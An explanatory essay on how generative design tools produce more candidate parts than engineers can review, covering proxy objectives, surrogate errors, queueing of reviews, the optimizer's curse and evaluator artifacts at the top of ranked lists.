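# Reviewer capacity when generative design produces more candidates than engineers can inspect

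## Generative design and the review it depends on

In generative design, an engineer specifies what a part must do, its loads and materials, and constraints such as spaces it must keep out of. Software then produces many designs from these inputs. A typical goal is to make a structure lighter. *Artificial Intelligence in Generative Design* (Peckham, Raines and colleagues, 2025), a review of 88 studies, cites three weight-saving projects that produced designs more than 40, 50 and 60 per cent lighter than those by experts.

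Each design the software produces is a candidate until an engineer approves it. Most candidates are never approved, and somebody has to decide which, if any, a workshop should make.

### From requirements to scored candidates

In an invented example, an engineer is designing a bracket to hold a 6 kg pump to the frame of a machine. The engineer starts with the parts of the shape that cannot change, four bolt holes on the frame side and two under the pump. Autodesk Fusion, a commercial design program, labels these "preserve geometry". The pump body and its hose become "obstacle geometry", where the software may not put material. According to Autodesk's *Generative design in Fusion 360*, the engineer ends up designing the negative space and stops thinking about how the finished part will look.

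The engineer then defines the load cases, each of which is a set of forces that the part must bear at the same time. For the bracket, the engineer enters five times the pump's weight to allow for jolts, or roughly 300 newtons downward. The engineer also fixes the frame-side bolt holes in place and specifies an aluminium alloy, a mass target of 300 grams and a manufacturing method.

The choice of manufacturing method brings further limits. Chahid, Aretos and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring generative design AI tools for astronomical instrumentation*, used Fusion to redesign the chassis of a CubeSat (a small satellite of standard dimensions) that would carry a folding telescope. For 3D printing, they entered a minimum thickness of 5 mm and an overhang angle of 45 degrees, because a steeper overhang needs temporary supports. For milling, they entered the dimensions of the cutting tool so that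 it could reach the part's features. For casting, they asked for a taper of at least 3 degrees. They aimed for maximum stiffness, a mass below 1.5 kg and a lowest natural frequency of at least 100 Hz.

The software then alternates between changing the shape and scoring it. Peckham and colleagues describe the main techniques. Density methods divide the permitted space into small elements and adjust the amount of material in each one, step by step, until the part is as stiff as possible for the amount of material allowed. Genetic algorithms score every design in a population, then mutate and recombine the better ones to produce the next generation.

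The search needs an evaluator, which is the simulation, formula or learned model that scores candidates. For a bracket, this is usually finite element analysis, which splits the part into small pieces and calculates how far each piece moves and how much stress it carries under the specified loads.

### The score and what it leaves out

The engineers want a bracket that holds the pump for years, that the workshop can make at a reasonable price, and that lets a technician reach the bolts. The evaluator computes only the bracket's mass and its stress under one downward load. A measurable score that stands in for what the engineers want is called a proxy objective. Every generative design study has one, and it is always narrower than the engineers' goals.

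Suppose a technician disconnects the hose once a month and pulls the pump sideways with a force of 200 newtons each time. Nobody entered that load. An early candidate has a diagonal rib that would resist the pull, but the rib carries almost none of the downward load. Removing it saves 60 grams and hardly changes the calculated stress, so the optimizer removes it. The resulting bracket weighs 240 grams, comfortably beats its target and ranks first, but it bends the first time someone services the pump.

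That bracket is an evaluator exploit, a design that scores well because of an error or omission in the evaluator. The software made no calculation errors and had no intent to deceive.

The optimizer looks for the lightest shape whose highest stress stays within the engineer's limit in each of *K* load cases. If one load case is left out, every shape that met all *K* limits still meets the remaining *K* − 1, and some lighter shapes may now meet them as well. The lowest attainable mass can therefore fall or stay the same, but it cannot rise. Because omitting a load often lowers it, a surprisingly light bracket is a reason to check the load list.

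The solver can also ignore loads that the engineer has entered. Autodesk warns in its help pages that if a model has 1 newton on one preserved region and 10,000 newtons on another, the solver may run into numerical problems and leave out the smaller load when it generates the shape. According to an Autodesk blog post, engineers cannot set up thermal stresses or dynamic loads as generative design objectives at all, and should simulate them separately.

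In *Six Generative Design Pitfalls to Avoid* (2023), Peter Bentley, a computer scientist with three decades in the field, says that the best design by the metric is "quite often" a cheat that exploits some loophole in the representation, the algorithm or the metric. This is a practitioner's impression, and he gives no count to support it. He advises looking at the designs as well as the numbers, and adds that designs with terrible scores sometimes contain a stroke of genius. A reviewer who reads only the scores can therefore accept a cheat or miss a brilliant idea.

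### Fast evaluators and slow ones

Finite element analysis takes time, and a genetic algorithm may have to run it on every candidate in every generation. Many researchers therefore train a surrogate model, a fast learned approximation of a slower simulation or experiment. Of the 88 studies that Peckham and colleagues reviewed, 43 used artificial intelligence in this way. A surrogate can run orders of magnitude faster than the solver it replaces, but it has to be trained on that solver's results. Producing them can take a lot of computation; one of the reviewed projects ran 31,200 fluid simulations.

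The tradeoff is lower accuracy, which 28 of the 88 studies named as a limitation. A learned model can score well on its own error measure and still be badly wrong about the part. Some of these models treat a structure as an image and learn to match a reference image pixel by pixel. A single wrong pixel barely changes the error measure, but it can be a break in a thin beam. Surrogates also tend to fail on designs unlike those in their training data. In a chapter of *2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing* (Lee, Su and colleagues, 2026), Ahmed, Chen and Fuge contrast learned models with ordinary simulation. An engineer can test a conventional solver by refining its mesh and seeing whether the answer settles, but a learned model's error bounds are hard to interpret, especially when the training data is hidden.

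The usual remedy is a high-fidelity check, either a more accurate simulation or a physical test, which is too slow or expensive to run on more than a few candidates. It catches many surrogate errors in the candidates it is run on, but it can't recover good designs that the search discarded because the surrogate scored them badly. As Peckham and colleagues note, the surrogate guides the search even when a finite element run verifies the final design.

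A more accurate simulation does not supply a missing requirement either. Autodesk's *Set up a Static Stress analysis of a generative design outcome* describes the follow-up check in Fusion, a stress study that the program builds automatically from the loads, constraints and materials of the generative study. For the pump bracket, the check would only confirm more precisely that the part survives the downward load. Autodesk recommends looking over the settings before solving but marks modifying them as optional. The check is useful for a different flaw, because the software lets up to 1 per cent of a design violate the safety factor during generation so that the process can continue. The stress study shows the engineer where to add material.

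A physical test has a better chance with the hose, though only if someone attaches one. Test plans are lists of loads too.

### Selection and approval

Engineers use the word "review" both for selecting which candidate to pursue and for approving a design to be built. The same person may do both, but the consequences of a mistake differ. An engineer who selects a poor candidate wastes a few days of work, and later checks may still expose the flaw. After an engineer approves a design, there is often no further check before the part enters service.

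In the CubeSat study, Chahid and colleagues leave the choice of geometry to the mechanical design engineer, who has to weigh the design constraints against each other and consider which manufacturing processes are available, how long they take and what they cost. They carried the 3D-printing option forward as a demonstration, although the software's design exceeded the overhang limit. That is reasonable at the selection stage, since an engineer can still edit the shape or plan supports.

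They exported the geometry to an editable format. They write that engineers usually refine it next, for instance by adding holes or simpler features that make the drawings and tolerances easier to specify. The engineer then runs a similar finite element study on the edited shape and compares the results with the original constraints. The design that reaches approval therefore differs somewhat from the candidate the generator scored, and that score does not account for the edits.

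Someone must also be accountable for approving a design. Ahmed, Chen and Fuge note that aviation regulators require auditable chains of evidence, and that it is unclear who signs off when a design comes from a black box.

Some companies already let software help decide whether a design passes. SimScale, which sells cloud simulation software, commissioned a survey of 350 senior engineering leaders in February 2026. In SimScale's *The State of Engineering AI 2026* (2026), 87 per cent said their organisations permit AI to make pass/fail decisions at design gates, the points where a project needs clearance to continue. That figure includes 79 per cent who said this came with checkpoints or review gates and 8 per cent whose organisations SimScale describes as allowing such decisions with no human in the loop. The survey also found that 71 per cent had mandatory human review of all AI outputs,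 24 per cent used spot checks and 5 per cent audited outputs afterwards. These answers describe company rules and don't show how long reviewers spend on each design.

### What a reviewer can catch

A competent engineer looking at the bracket knows things that nobody put into the study. This knowledge can help them spot several kinds of flaw that the evaluator, as configured, cannot detect.

- Missing requirements come first, because every later calculation inherits them. Someone who has serviced such a pump knows that people tug the hose, and will ask what resists a sideways pull.
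- A shape can satisfy every stress limit and still be hard to make. Chahid and colleagues judged their results far from ready for manufacturing: machined and cast versions still needed features for holding the part during work or measurement, and the printed version needed more analysis of orientation and supports. Research has not pressed hard on this. Only 3 of the 88 studies in the review by Peckham and colleagues named manufacturability as an aim for future work.
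- Maintenance access is easy to forget in a model that contains no people. NASA, which uses generative design for spacecraft structures, notes that complex builds may need room for technicians' hands, and that the designer may have to block out a path to keep material clear of a laser beam or optical sensor. Ahmed, Chen and Fuge list ease of inspection and maintainability among the objectives that engineers care about and do not explicitly write into the software's goals.
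- Some shapes simply look wrong. Ryan McClelland, the NASA engineer behind this work, said that "the algorithms do need a human eye", because the software can sometimes make structures too thin. An implausibly slender arm may point to a coarse mesh, a wrong material value or a load that dropped out.

Engineers can add much of this knowledge to the study once someone has stated it. After the reviewer asks about the hose, an engineer enters the sideways pull as a second load case, and the next run keeps the rib. The algorithm can still miss a stated constraint, as it did with the overhang limit. Chahid and colleagues attribute that failure to the arrangement of preserved and forbidden regions, which left the algorithm too little room to meet the limit.

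Engineers can also misjudge a part by eye, and an unfamiliar shape is not necessarily weak. NASA also analyses its generated parts with its standard validation software to find potential points of failure, and McClelland reports in NASA's *Generative Design* that the process "actually lowers risk". This is the developer's own assessment of parts that went through those checks, and it is little evidence about generated parts in general.

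### How many candidates, and how widely engineers use the tools

The CubeSat team obtained more than 80 designs in less than two hours. The software generated a solution for each combination of material and manufacturing method, and the team added runs with different limits on how far the chassis could bend. All the designs met the 100 Hz requirement, so it did not narrow the choice.

NASA (2024) compares human and generated designs for the tip/tilt bracket of its EXCITE mission. A designer and an analyst spent two days on the human designs, while the software completed two designs in about an hour. NASA says the generated designs were stiffer, stronger and easier to manufacture. McClelland, quoted in Dezeen's *NASA uses AI to design hardware*, estimates that people generally complete one iteration every week or two and the software about one a minute. Most of the software's iterations are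 intermediate steps that no engineer needs to inspect, so the one-a-minute figure overstates the reviewing work.

The numbers are smaller across whole development programmes. The leaders in SimScale's survey put the average at 56 design variants per programme with AI-enabled workflows and 17 with conventional ones. Five per cent reported more than 200. The Dream Lens research study, which tested software for browsing large sets of designs, used thousands.

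*Engineering Technology Outlook 2026* (Albright, 2025) reports that 12 per cent of 194 surveyed readers of the trade magazine *Digital Engineering* used generative design, down from 16 per cent a year earlier. The share planning to adopt it within two years also fell, to 18 per cent. By comparison, 48 per cent used simulation software and 33 per cent used some form of AI or machine learning. Albright suggests that newer AI-based tools may be making generative design less prominent as a standalone product. If so, the 12 per cent figure would exclude some engineers who get generated candidates in other ways.

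Adoption appears much higher in SimScale's survey, where 92 per cent of respondents had deployed surrogate models and 80 per cent were running AI pilots. But the respondents were senior managers at companies with more than 1,000 employees, answering broader questions for a vendor with an interest in the result. Even so, only 8 per cent used surrogates extensively, and 9 per cent had a mature AI programme. Chahid and colleagues offer a practical reason for the slow uptake of generative design: setting up a study takes so long that it is worthwhile mainly for critical, high-value parts. A missed flaw is also most serious in those parts.

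Review capacity is the number of designs that qualified engineers can inspect to a stated depth in a given time. It matters because people often defend narrow design tools as safe by saying that engineers will catch their errors. This argument assumes that flaws stay local, visible and correctable, and that an engineer has enough time to find an error, such as a missing load case for a bracket, before the part is in service. A faster generator produces more candidates without giving engineers more time to inspect them.

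## How candidate numbers compare with review hours

Suppose the generator produces 1,000 candidates for the hypothetical pump bracket, and an engineer needs 20 minutes to look at each one's shape, read its stress plot and think about loads that nobody entered. Inspecting all of them would take about 333 hours. Two engineers who can each spare 15 hours a week can inspect 90 candidates a week between them. After one week, their coverage, the share of candidates that receive any human inspection, is 9 per cent. They need just over 11 weeks to inspect all 1,000.

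If *R* reviewers each have *h* hours, and each of *N* candidates takes *t* hours to inspect, coverage is *Rh*/(*Nt*), capped at 100 per cent. Doubling the number of candidates therefore lowers coverage as much as losing half the reviewers.

Reviewers also miss flaws in the designs they inspect. If the two engineers pick their 90 brackets at random and notice 80 per cent of the flaws in them, they find about 7 per cent of the flaws in the set in the first week. This estimate applies to flaws in individual candidates, such as an arm that is too thin, but the missing sideways pull on the hose affects every bracket in the run, so an engineer might spot it in the first one.

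Real projects often have far fewer than 1,000 candidates. At 20 minutes each, the CubeSat team's 80 or so designs would take about 27 hours to inspect. The average of 56 variants per programme in SimScale's survey would take 19 hours, compared with 6 hours for the 17 variants of a conventional programme. Two engineers could keep up with these workloads. But if each inspection took two hours because the engineer reran the stress study with extra loads, the 56 variants would take 112 hours, or nearly four weeks of the pair's review time.

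### Why waits grow before reviewers run out of hours

In many offices, designs come in from several projects at irregular times, so a design may have to wait even when the reviewer has enough hours overall. In M/M/1, the simplest model in queueing theory, one reviewer takes designs in order of arrival. Designs arrive at random at an average rate λ, and the reviewer can finish them at an average rate μ. Review times also vary randomly, with many short ones and a few long ones. The ratio ρ = λ/μ is the reviewer's utilisation, the share of available review time that the work fills.

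At utilisation ρ, an average of ρ/(1 − ρ) designs are ahead of a new one, including the one under review. Each takes one review time on average, so the mean wait is ρ/(1 − ρ) times the mean review time. That multiple is 0.8/0.2 = 4 at 80 per cent utilisation and 0.95/0.05 = 19 at 95 per cent. If reviews average 20 minutes, the mean wait rises from 80 minutes to 6 hours 20 minutes, counting only the hours when the engineer is reviewing. An engineer who reviews for three hours a day would need more than two days to work through the longer wait.

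One engineer with 15 review hours a week can finish 45 brackets. At 80 per cent utilisation, 36 brackets arrive each week, and at 95 per cent, just under 43. Those extra brackets, about seven a week, make the wait almost five times as long. If brackets arrive as fast as the engineer can review them, or faster, the backlog keeps growing. A reviewer's free hours keep the wait short, though a manager may see them as waste.

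Kingman's formula, a standard approximation, adjusts the wait for more or less irregular work by multiplying the M/M/1 result by (*c*ₐ² + *c*ₛ²)/2. The term *c*ₐ is the standard deviation of the gaps between arrivals divided by their mean, and *c*ₛ is the same ratio for review times. Both equal 1 in the M/M/1 model. If every inspection took exactly 20 minutes, the wait at 95 per cent utilisation would fall to 9.5 review times. If instead designs came in bursts that raised *c*ₐ to 2, the wait would rise to 47.5 review times. Generators deliver candidates in batches, so the M/M/1 figure is probably too low for a team that sends whole batches to review.

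### What an overloaded team can do

A team with more designs than review hours can wait, add reviewers, inspect fewer designs, inspect each one faster, or generate fewer.

| Response | Result for the bracket | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Two engineers inspect all 1,000 in 11 weeks | The project is late |
| Add reviewers | 23 engineers inspect all 1,000 in a week | Qualified people leave other work |
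| Inspect fewer | Two engineers inspect 90 in a week | Nobody looks at the other 910 |
| Inspect faster | Two engineers inspect all 1,000 in a week, at 1.8 minutes each | Less chance of noticing a missing load |
| Generate fewer | Two engineers inspect all 90 candidates in a week | The search may miss a better bracket |

An extra reviewer helps most when designs arrive steadily and one person is already close to full capacity. When a reviewer is at 95 per cent utilisation, adding a second engineer to the same queue cuts the mean wait in the model from over six hours to about six minutes. If 1,000 designs arrive at once, the second engineer only halves the time needed to review them.

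Some of the extra review hours could come from design work that the software now does. Brian Neff, an engineer at Liquid Instruments, which has its own generative tool for test equipment, told EEWorld that if engineers generate designs ten times faster and verification stays the same, "you've just shifted the bottleneck, or made it worse". But he argued that disciplined teams can move the time they save into verification, and that AI can suggest failure scenarios an engineer overlooked. If the generator saved each bracket engineer 10 hours a week and all of it went to review, the pair could inspect 150 brackets in a week instead of 90, which would still leave 85 per cent of the set unseen.

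Company policy can rule out some of these options. A company that requires human review of all AI outputs, as most in SimScale's survey did, can't leave some designs uninspected. If it also keeps the same staff, deadlines and number of candidates, its reviewers have to spend less time on each one. This can happen without anyone deciding it, and the approval records may not show the change.

### Checking only the design to be built

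The workshop will make only one bracket, so an engineer might reasonably object that only one needs checking and the 333 hours of review are unnecessary.

Approval work grows with the number of designs a company issues for manufacture. If it issues one bracket, an engineer can spend a whole day on it whether the generator produced 10 candidates or 10,000. Selection work grows with the number of candidates only if people do the selecting.

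If engineers check only the top-ranked design, however, the evaluator has made the selection. In the bracket study, it ranked the 240-gram design without the diagonal rib first. A careful engineer would ask about the hose and reject that design, but the next candidate probably lacks the rib too, because the evaluator used the same score to rank both. Working down the list doesn't help much until someone adds the sideways load and reruns the study.

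A successful check shows that this bracket is acceptable, but not whether the one ranked 37th would have been easier to service. For many parts that is enough, because a company can safely build a bracket that passes a thorough approval even if a better one existed. But approval then has to catch everything the evaluator missed, so it can't be brief.

Companies may also issue more designs when generating them takes less work. A firm that used one standard bracket for ten pumps might now design a lighter bracket for each pump, and would then have ten designs to approve.

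### How much checking one design can take

Checking a single chip design can take a great deal of work. Before a factory makes a chip, engineers test whether its logic does what the specification requires, a step called functional verification. Siemens EDA, which sells software for this step, has tracked it since 2007 in surveys run by Wilson Research Group.

Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* found that verification takes roughly half of project time and that most projects are behind schedule. The survey had 604 participants, 320 working on custom chips and 284 on FPGAs, chips whose logic engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Verification's share of project time was similar in 2018, when Siemens' *Part 8* of that year's results put the average for custom chips at 53 per cent, with large differences between projects. According to Siemens' *Part 8* of the 2022 results,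 one reason for such differences is that projects that mostly reuse verified blocks need little verification, while those with a lot of new design need much more. A generated bracket is closer to a project with a lot of new design, because nobody has used that shape before.

In the 2022 results, custom-chip projects had about one verification engineer for every design engineer at peak, and some processor projects had five. Design engineers spent 49 per cent of their time on verification. From 2007 to 2022, demand for verification engineers grew by 6.2 per cent a year and demand for design engineers by 2.7 per cent. That comes to about 2.5 times as many verification engineers and 1.5 times as many design engineers.

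These averages don't show that about three quarters of the engineering hours go into checking, because peak headcounts don't measure hours worked. In Siemens' *Part 6* (2013), Harry Foster, the chief verification scientist at Siemens who presents the surveys, discussed a similar claim some people were making, that verification took 70 per cent of a project's effort. He wrote that he couldn't conclude this from the data and would find it difficult to put any number on verification effort, although it seemed to be increasing.

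Debugging, or working out what is wrong after a test fails, takes up 47 per cent of verification time, according to SemiWiki, a trade site reporting on one of Foster's talks. The 20 minutes for inspecting a bracket don't include debugging. If one bracket in ten has a problem that takes two hours to trace, the average review rises from 20 minutes to 32, and the two engineers can handle 56 brackets a week instead of 90. The occasional long review also makes review times vary more, which lengthens the queue.

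More checking has not produced more chips that work first time. First-silicon success, the share of projects that need no second version of the chip before production, was 32 per cent in 2020, 24 per cent in 2022 and 14 per cent in 2024, according to a Siemens executive quoted in Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success*. In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*, Foster reports a further fall to 5 per cent for custom chips. He thinks that chips now combine more processors, software and security requirements, and that more failures come from interactions between them. He doesn't think the data support a single explanation such as a shortage of verification engineers. Some chips fail in much the same way as the bracket without its rib. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes chips in which each block is correct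 and every planned test passes, but the finished product still fails under real operating conditions.

The drop from 24 to 14 per cent may partly reflect a change in who was surveyed. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* says that the survey recruited participants from industry lists until 2022 and through a sample provider from 2024, although Siemens EDA's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* for 2024 says that year's sample also came from industry lists. The fall from 14 to 5 per cent is a better comparison because, according to the later methodology paper, both surveys used a sample provider. But especially many of the 2026 participants came from processor and AI chip projects, and everyone answered about their most important current design, which may be harder than average. Siemens, which sells products for the problem the survey describes,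 also wrote the 2024 survey's questions and analysed the answers.

Chip teams also use AI to check designs. SemiWiki reports that in the 2022 survey, 17 per cent of FPGA projects and 21 per cent of custom-chip projects had used data mining or AI around their tools, not counting features that tool vendors supplied. For 2026, Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* reports that 82.8 per cent of participants used AI or machine learning beyond pilot projects, mainly for debugging, writing tests and analysing test coverage, but only 9 per cent called it broadly integrated. The 2026 survey defined AI broadly, so comparing the two sets of figures doesn't reliably show growth. Participants most often named better productivity and faster debugging as the benefits, so AI may be increasing review capacity as well as the number of designs. But these are opinions and don't show how many more flaws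 the teams found.

A bracket is much simpler than a processor, so its approval shouldn't be expected to take half a project. Chip teams also mostly verify one design in depth, so we can learn about approval from their figures, but very little about choosing among 1,000 candidates.

### What extra candidates are worth

Generating fewer designs is the cheapest response to overload if the extra ones add little. Suppose the candidates' true quality follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and each candidate is an independent draw from it. From a general formula that Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives, the expected quality of the best of *N* candidates is

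*E*(*N*) = *N* ∫ *x* Φ(*x*)^(*N*−1) φ(*x*) d*x*,

measured in standard deviations above the average. Here φ(*x*) is the probability density of a candidate having quality *x*, and Φ(*x*)^(*N*−1) is the probability that all the others are worse. The factor *N* is there because any of the candidates could be the best.

Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates exact values for small *N* and compares approximations for larger *N*. In the table below, lower mass means higher quality, and the brackets' masses have a standard deviation of 20 grams.

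| Candidates | Expected best, in standard deviations | Grams lighter than average | Hours to inspect all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 31 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 50 | 33 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 65 | 333 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 77 | 3,333 |

Going from 10 candidates to 100 saves another 19 grams and takes 30 more hours of inspection. Going from 100 to 1,000 saves about 15 grams for 300 more hours, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 saves about 12 grams for 3,000 more. The gain from each extra bracket shrinks even faster. The tenth lowers the expected mass of the best by about 1.1 grams, the hundredth by 0.07 grams and the thousandth by roughly 0.006 grams, and each takes 20 minutes to inspect. Gwern gives a simple upper bound, √(2 ln *N*), that flattens in the same way, although it is far too high for small sets.

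Extra candidates can help less or more in a real search than in this model. An optimizer often produces near-copies of its best designs, so 1,000 candidates may be equivalent to far fewer independent draws. But a search that learns from earlier candidates can improve faster than random sampling. Extra candidates also help more if a few designs are far better than the rest, and Bentley says strokes of genius can turn up among terrible scores.

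The extra 15 grams from 1,000 candidates are worth pursuing if software does the sorting, because the computer time may cost little and inspecting the 20 best-scoring brackets takes less than seven hours. But the table uses each bracket's true quality, while the software can sort only by score, and a candidate may rank near the top partly because of an error in the evaluator.

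## Why the top of a ranked list collects evaluator errors

A bracket can rank first because it is good, because its score is too high, or for both reasons. Engineers who take the top-ranked candidate are therefore selecting for error as well as quality. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the chosen option will on average turn out worse than its estimate, even if the errors in the estimates average out to zero. The paper is about business decisions, but its argument applies to any list sorted by an imperfect score.

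### Deriving the overstatement

Let a candidate's score be *V* + *X*, where *V* is its true value and *X* is the evaluator's error. Suppose *V* and *X* are independent and normally distributed across candidates. *V* has a standard deviation of σ_true, and *X* has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ_error.

The variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(σ_true² + σ_error²). On average, the best of *N* scores lies *E*(*N*) of these standard deviations above the mean, where *E*(*N*) is the expected maximum from the previous section, about 1.5 for 10 candidates and 3.2 for 1,000.

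Some of the winner's lead is quality and the rest is error. When two independent normal quantities add up to a known total, each one accounts, on average, for a share of the lead equal to its share of the variance. The share due to error is σ_error²/(σ_true² + σ_error²). Multiplying the winner's lead by this share gives the expected overstatement:

σ_error² / √(σ_true² + σ_error²) × *E*(*N*).

The remainder, σ_true² / √(σ_true² + σ_error²) × *E*(*N*), is the amount by which the winner's true value exceeds the average. If both standard deviations equal 1, the winner's score overstates its true value by about 1.1 with 10 candidates and 2.3 with 1,000, and its true value exceeds the average by the same amounts.

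The software calculates the bracket's mass almost exactly, so the errors that matter are in the stress. An engineer could express these errors in grams, as the metal a bracket would have to gain or lose to bring its real stress to the limit. The score is then the mass the software reports, and the true value is the mass after this correction. In the table, the corrected masses have an invented standard deviation of 20 grams, as before, and so do the errors.

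| Candidates | Winner's apparent saving over the average | Winner's real saving | Real saving if the ranking were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44 g | 22 g | 31 g |
| 100 | 71 g | 35 g | 50 g |
| 1,000 | 92 g | 46 g | 65 g |
| 10,000 | 109 g | 54 g | 77 g |

With 1,000 candidates, ranking errors lead the engineer to pick a bracket that saves 19 grams less than the best one in the set. If the engineer also believes the score, the company will expect the chosen bracket to save 46 grams more than it does.

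A more accurate evaluator reduces the overstatement by a larger proportion than it reduces the errors. If the standard deviation of the errors fell from 20 grams to 10, the overstatement for 1,000 candidates would drop from 46 grams to about 14, and the real saving would rise to 58 grams.

The formula covers only errors that differ between candidates. If someone enters too high a strength for the aluminium, every bracket looks better than it is by a similar amount. This error hardly changes the ranking, but it adds to the overstatement from selection.

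### A reasonable choice with a misleading score

The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse is a problem with the estimate and doesn't mean the optimizer is choosing badly. In the bracket model, where all the scores are equally reliable, the top-ranked bracket is still the best bet among the 1,000, though it will tend to perform worse than its score indicates.

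Smith and Winkler illustrated this with three options whose estimates each had a standard deviation of 1. If the options are equally good, the highest estimate overstates its option's value by 0.85 on average. If their true values are one standard deviation apart, the decision-maker picks the best option 73 per cent of the time, but the estimate still overstates the chosen option's value by an average of 0.54. The original paper gave 0.22 for that case because of a mistake in the simulation. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the figure in *Correction to The Optimizer's Curse* and reported that the overstatement shrinks more slowly than they had first thought as the options move apart.

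The overstatement matters most when a company compares the winner with something outside the list. Suppose the company has a standard bracket whose mass and strength it knows from years of use. It might pay to change the drawings and retrain the workshop for a generated bracket that appears 92 grams lighter than the average candidate, but the change may not be worth the cost if the true difference is 46 grams. The standard bracket's figures aren't overstated in this way, because nobody picked it for having the best score out of 1,000.

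Smith and Winkler recommend pulling each estimate towards the average before using it. In the normal model, the corrected lead is the apparent lead multiplied by σ_true²/(σ_true² + σ_error²). If every candidate has the same error variance, this correction shrinks all the leads in proportion and leaves the order unchanged. The order can change when some scores are less reliable than others. For example, an unusual bracket might look 90 grams lighter than average, with a typical error of 20 grams, while a conventional one looks 70 grams lighter, with a typical error of 10 grams. If the correction multiplies the first lead by 0.5 and the second by 0.8, the unusual bracket's lead drops to 45 grams and the conventional one's to 56, so the conventional bracket now ranks higher.

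*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, 2026) reports that a method of this family is practical at scale and had less bias than existing methods in evaluations at Meta Platforms. But the correction needs an estimate of how large the evaluator's errors are. For brackets, that means comparing some scores with high-fidelity checks, and the sample should include unusual shapes, since an optimizer tends to find them.

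### Why accuracy on test data isn't enough

Even if a surrogate model is accurate in testing, these errors may not be negligible. Developers usually measure accuracy on held-out data, which are examples kept back from training but drawn from the same source. The optimizer, however, looks for designs with extreme scores, which may be unlike anything in that data.

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, demonstrated the problem by simulating the assignment of refugees to cities, where the goal was to help more of them find work. They built the simulation so that no assignment could beat a random one. They then applied a published method that uses a model both to choose the assignments and to estimate their benefit, and it estimated employment gains of around 60 per cent. They also proved that such false gains can occur even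 when the model is accurate and well calibrated on held-out data and a second model, trained on separate data, does the evaluation. Both models can be biased in the same direction where data is scarce.

A similar problem occurs in the design of on-chip inductors, small metal spirals that store magnetic energy in radio circuits. In *HFORD*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe surrogate models that are accurate on held-out data but whose top-scoring designs miss the target badly in a full electromagnetic simulation. They call this an "optimization illusion" and say it occurs especially near the limits of performance, where the search has moved beyond the training data. They don't report how often it happens.

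σ_error varies across designs. If it is larger among extreme designs, using an error figure from ordinary designs will underestimate the overstatement at the top of the list.

A high-fidelity check on the top-ranked bracket gives a fairer estimate of its performance, because the errors in that check didn't affect which bracket was chosen. If engineers run the check on 20 candidates and take the best result, they reintroduce the winner's curse, though a smaller one if the check is accurate.

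### Light and heavy tails

In the bracket table, the winner's real saving keeps growing as candidates are added. That depends on the errors following a normal distribution.

Suppose quality *V* and error *X* are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and a candidate scores 6 above the average. Its quality and error could each be 3 above average, or its quality could be average and its error 6 above. The even split is about 8,000 times likelier, because the normal distribution falls so steeply that two fairly unusual values are far more likely than one extremely unusual value. Under these distributions, a very high score is therefore good evidence of quality.

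In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding *x* shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of *x*, so extreme values are less rare than in a light-tailed one. If the evaluator's errors are heavy-tailed and the true values are not, a very high score most likely comes from one very large error on a candidate of ordinary quality.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) analyze what happens when someone accepts only candidates that score above a threshold and keeps raising it. If the errors have a sufficiently heavy tail and the true values a sufficiently lighter one, the expected true value of the accepted candidates falls back to the average of the whole set, so very strict selection does no better than picking at random. If the errors have a light enough tail and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without bound.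 Both theorems assume that a candidate's error is independent of its quality, which Kwa and colleagues say seems to be false in practice.

The theorems describe limits, and a bracket can't save more than its entire mass. But a few gross errors can have much the same effect in a finite set. Suppose one bracket in 1,000 has an arm so thin that the mesh misses it, so its score overstates its saving by 150 grams. The other brackets have normal errors, as before.

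With 10 candidates, the set almost never contains a faulty bracket, and the top-ranked bracket has an average real saving of about 22 grams. With 100 candidates, the average is about 32 grams. With 1,000, there is a 63 per cent chance of at least one faulty bracket, which almost always ranks first. The average real saving falls to about 20 grams, so once someone has corrected any fault, the bracket is heavier on average than one chosen from 100 candidates.

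With 10,000 candidates, the real saving recovers to about 30 grams, because around ten brackets share the fault and the best of them usually ranks first. An engineer who opened the top ten would find the same mistake in most of them.

Kwa and colleagues studied reward models, which score the output of language models during training. They sampled tens of thousands of outputs and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed, but they caution that this only suggests the errors are light-tailed too. Their result isn't evidence about errors in finite element analysis. Small differences due to mesh size may well be light-tailed, while a dropped load or a missed arm looks more like the rare gross error in the example.

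### Measurements from drug discovery

The clearest data on how errors collect at the top of a list comes from molecular docking. Docking software fits a virtual molecule into a pocket in a protein and scores the fit, because a molecule that fits may bind to the protein and alter its behaviour. Chemists can then make and test only a limited number of the high-ranking molecules, so they have the same problem as an engineer with a long list of brackets.

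Between 2016 and 2023, the number of molecules readily available for such screens grew from 3.5 million to over 29 billion, mostly molecules that have not been made yet but that suppliers could make on request. Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet (2023), in *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries*, examined how this growth affects the ranking. They docked hundreds of millions of molecules or more against each of three proteins, then drew random subsets ranging from 100,000 molecules upwards to see what the best scores would have been in smaller libraries.

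The scores of the top 5,000 molecules improved steadily with each tenfold increase in library size. The score of the single best molecule improved even faster in the largest libraries. The researchers inspected these leading molecules and found that their scores were wrong. The molecules were evaluator exploits, which the paper calls artifacts.

The errors varied between proteins. For the dopamine receptor D4, the main problem was molecules in strained shapes. For the σ2 receptor, the software underestimated the energy that some molecules need to shed the water around them. It also scored many molecules in the wrong tautomer, a form of the same molecule with a hydrogen atom in a different place. In a screen of 1.3 billion molecules against σ2, over 98 per cent of the top 100 had the wrong tautomer. Beyond the top 100,000, artifacts of this kind almost disappeared.

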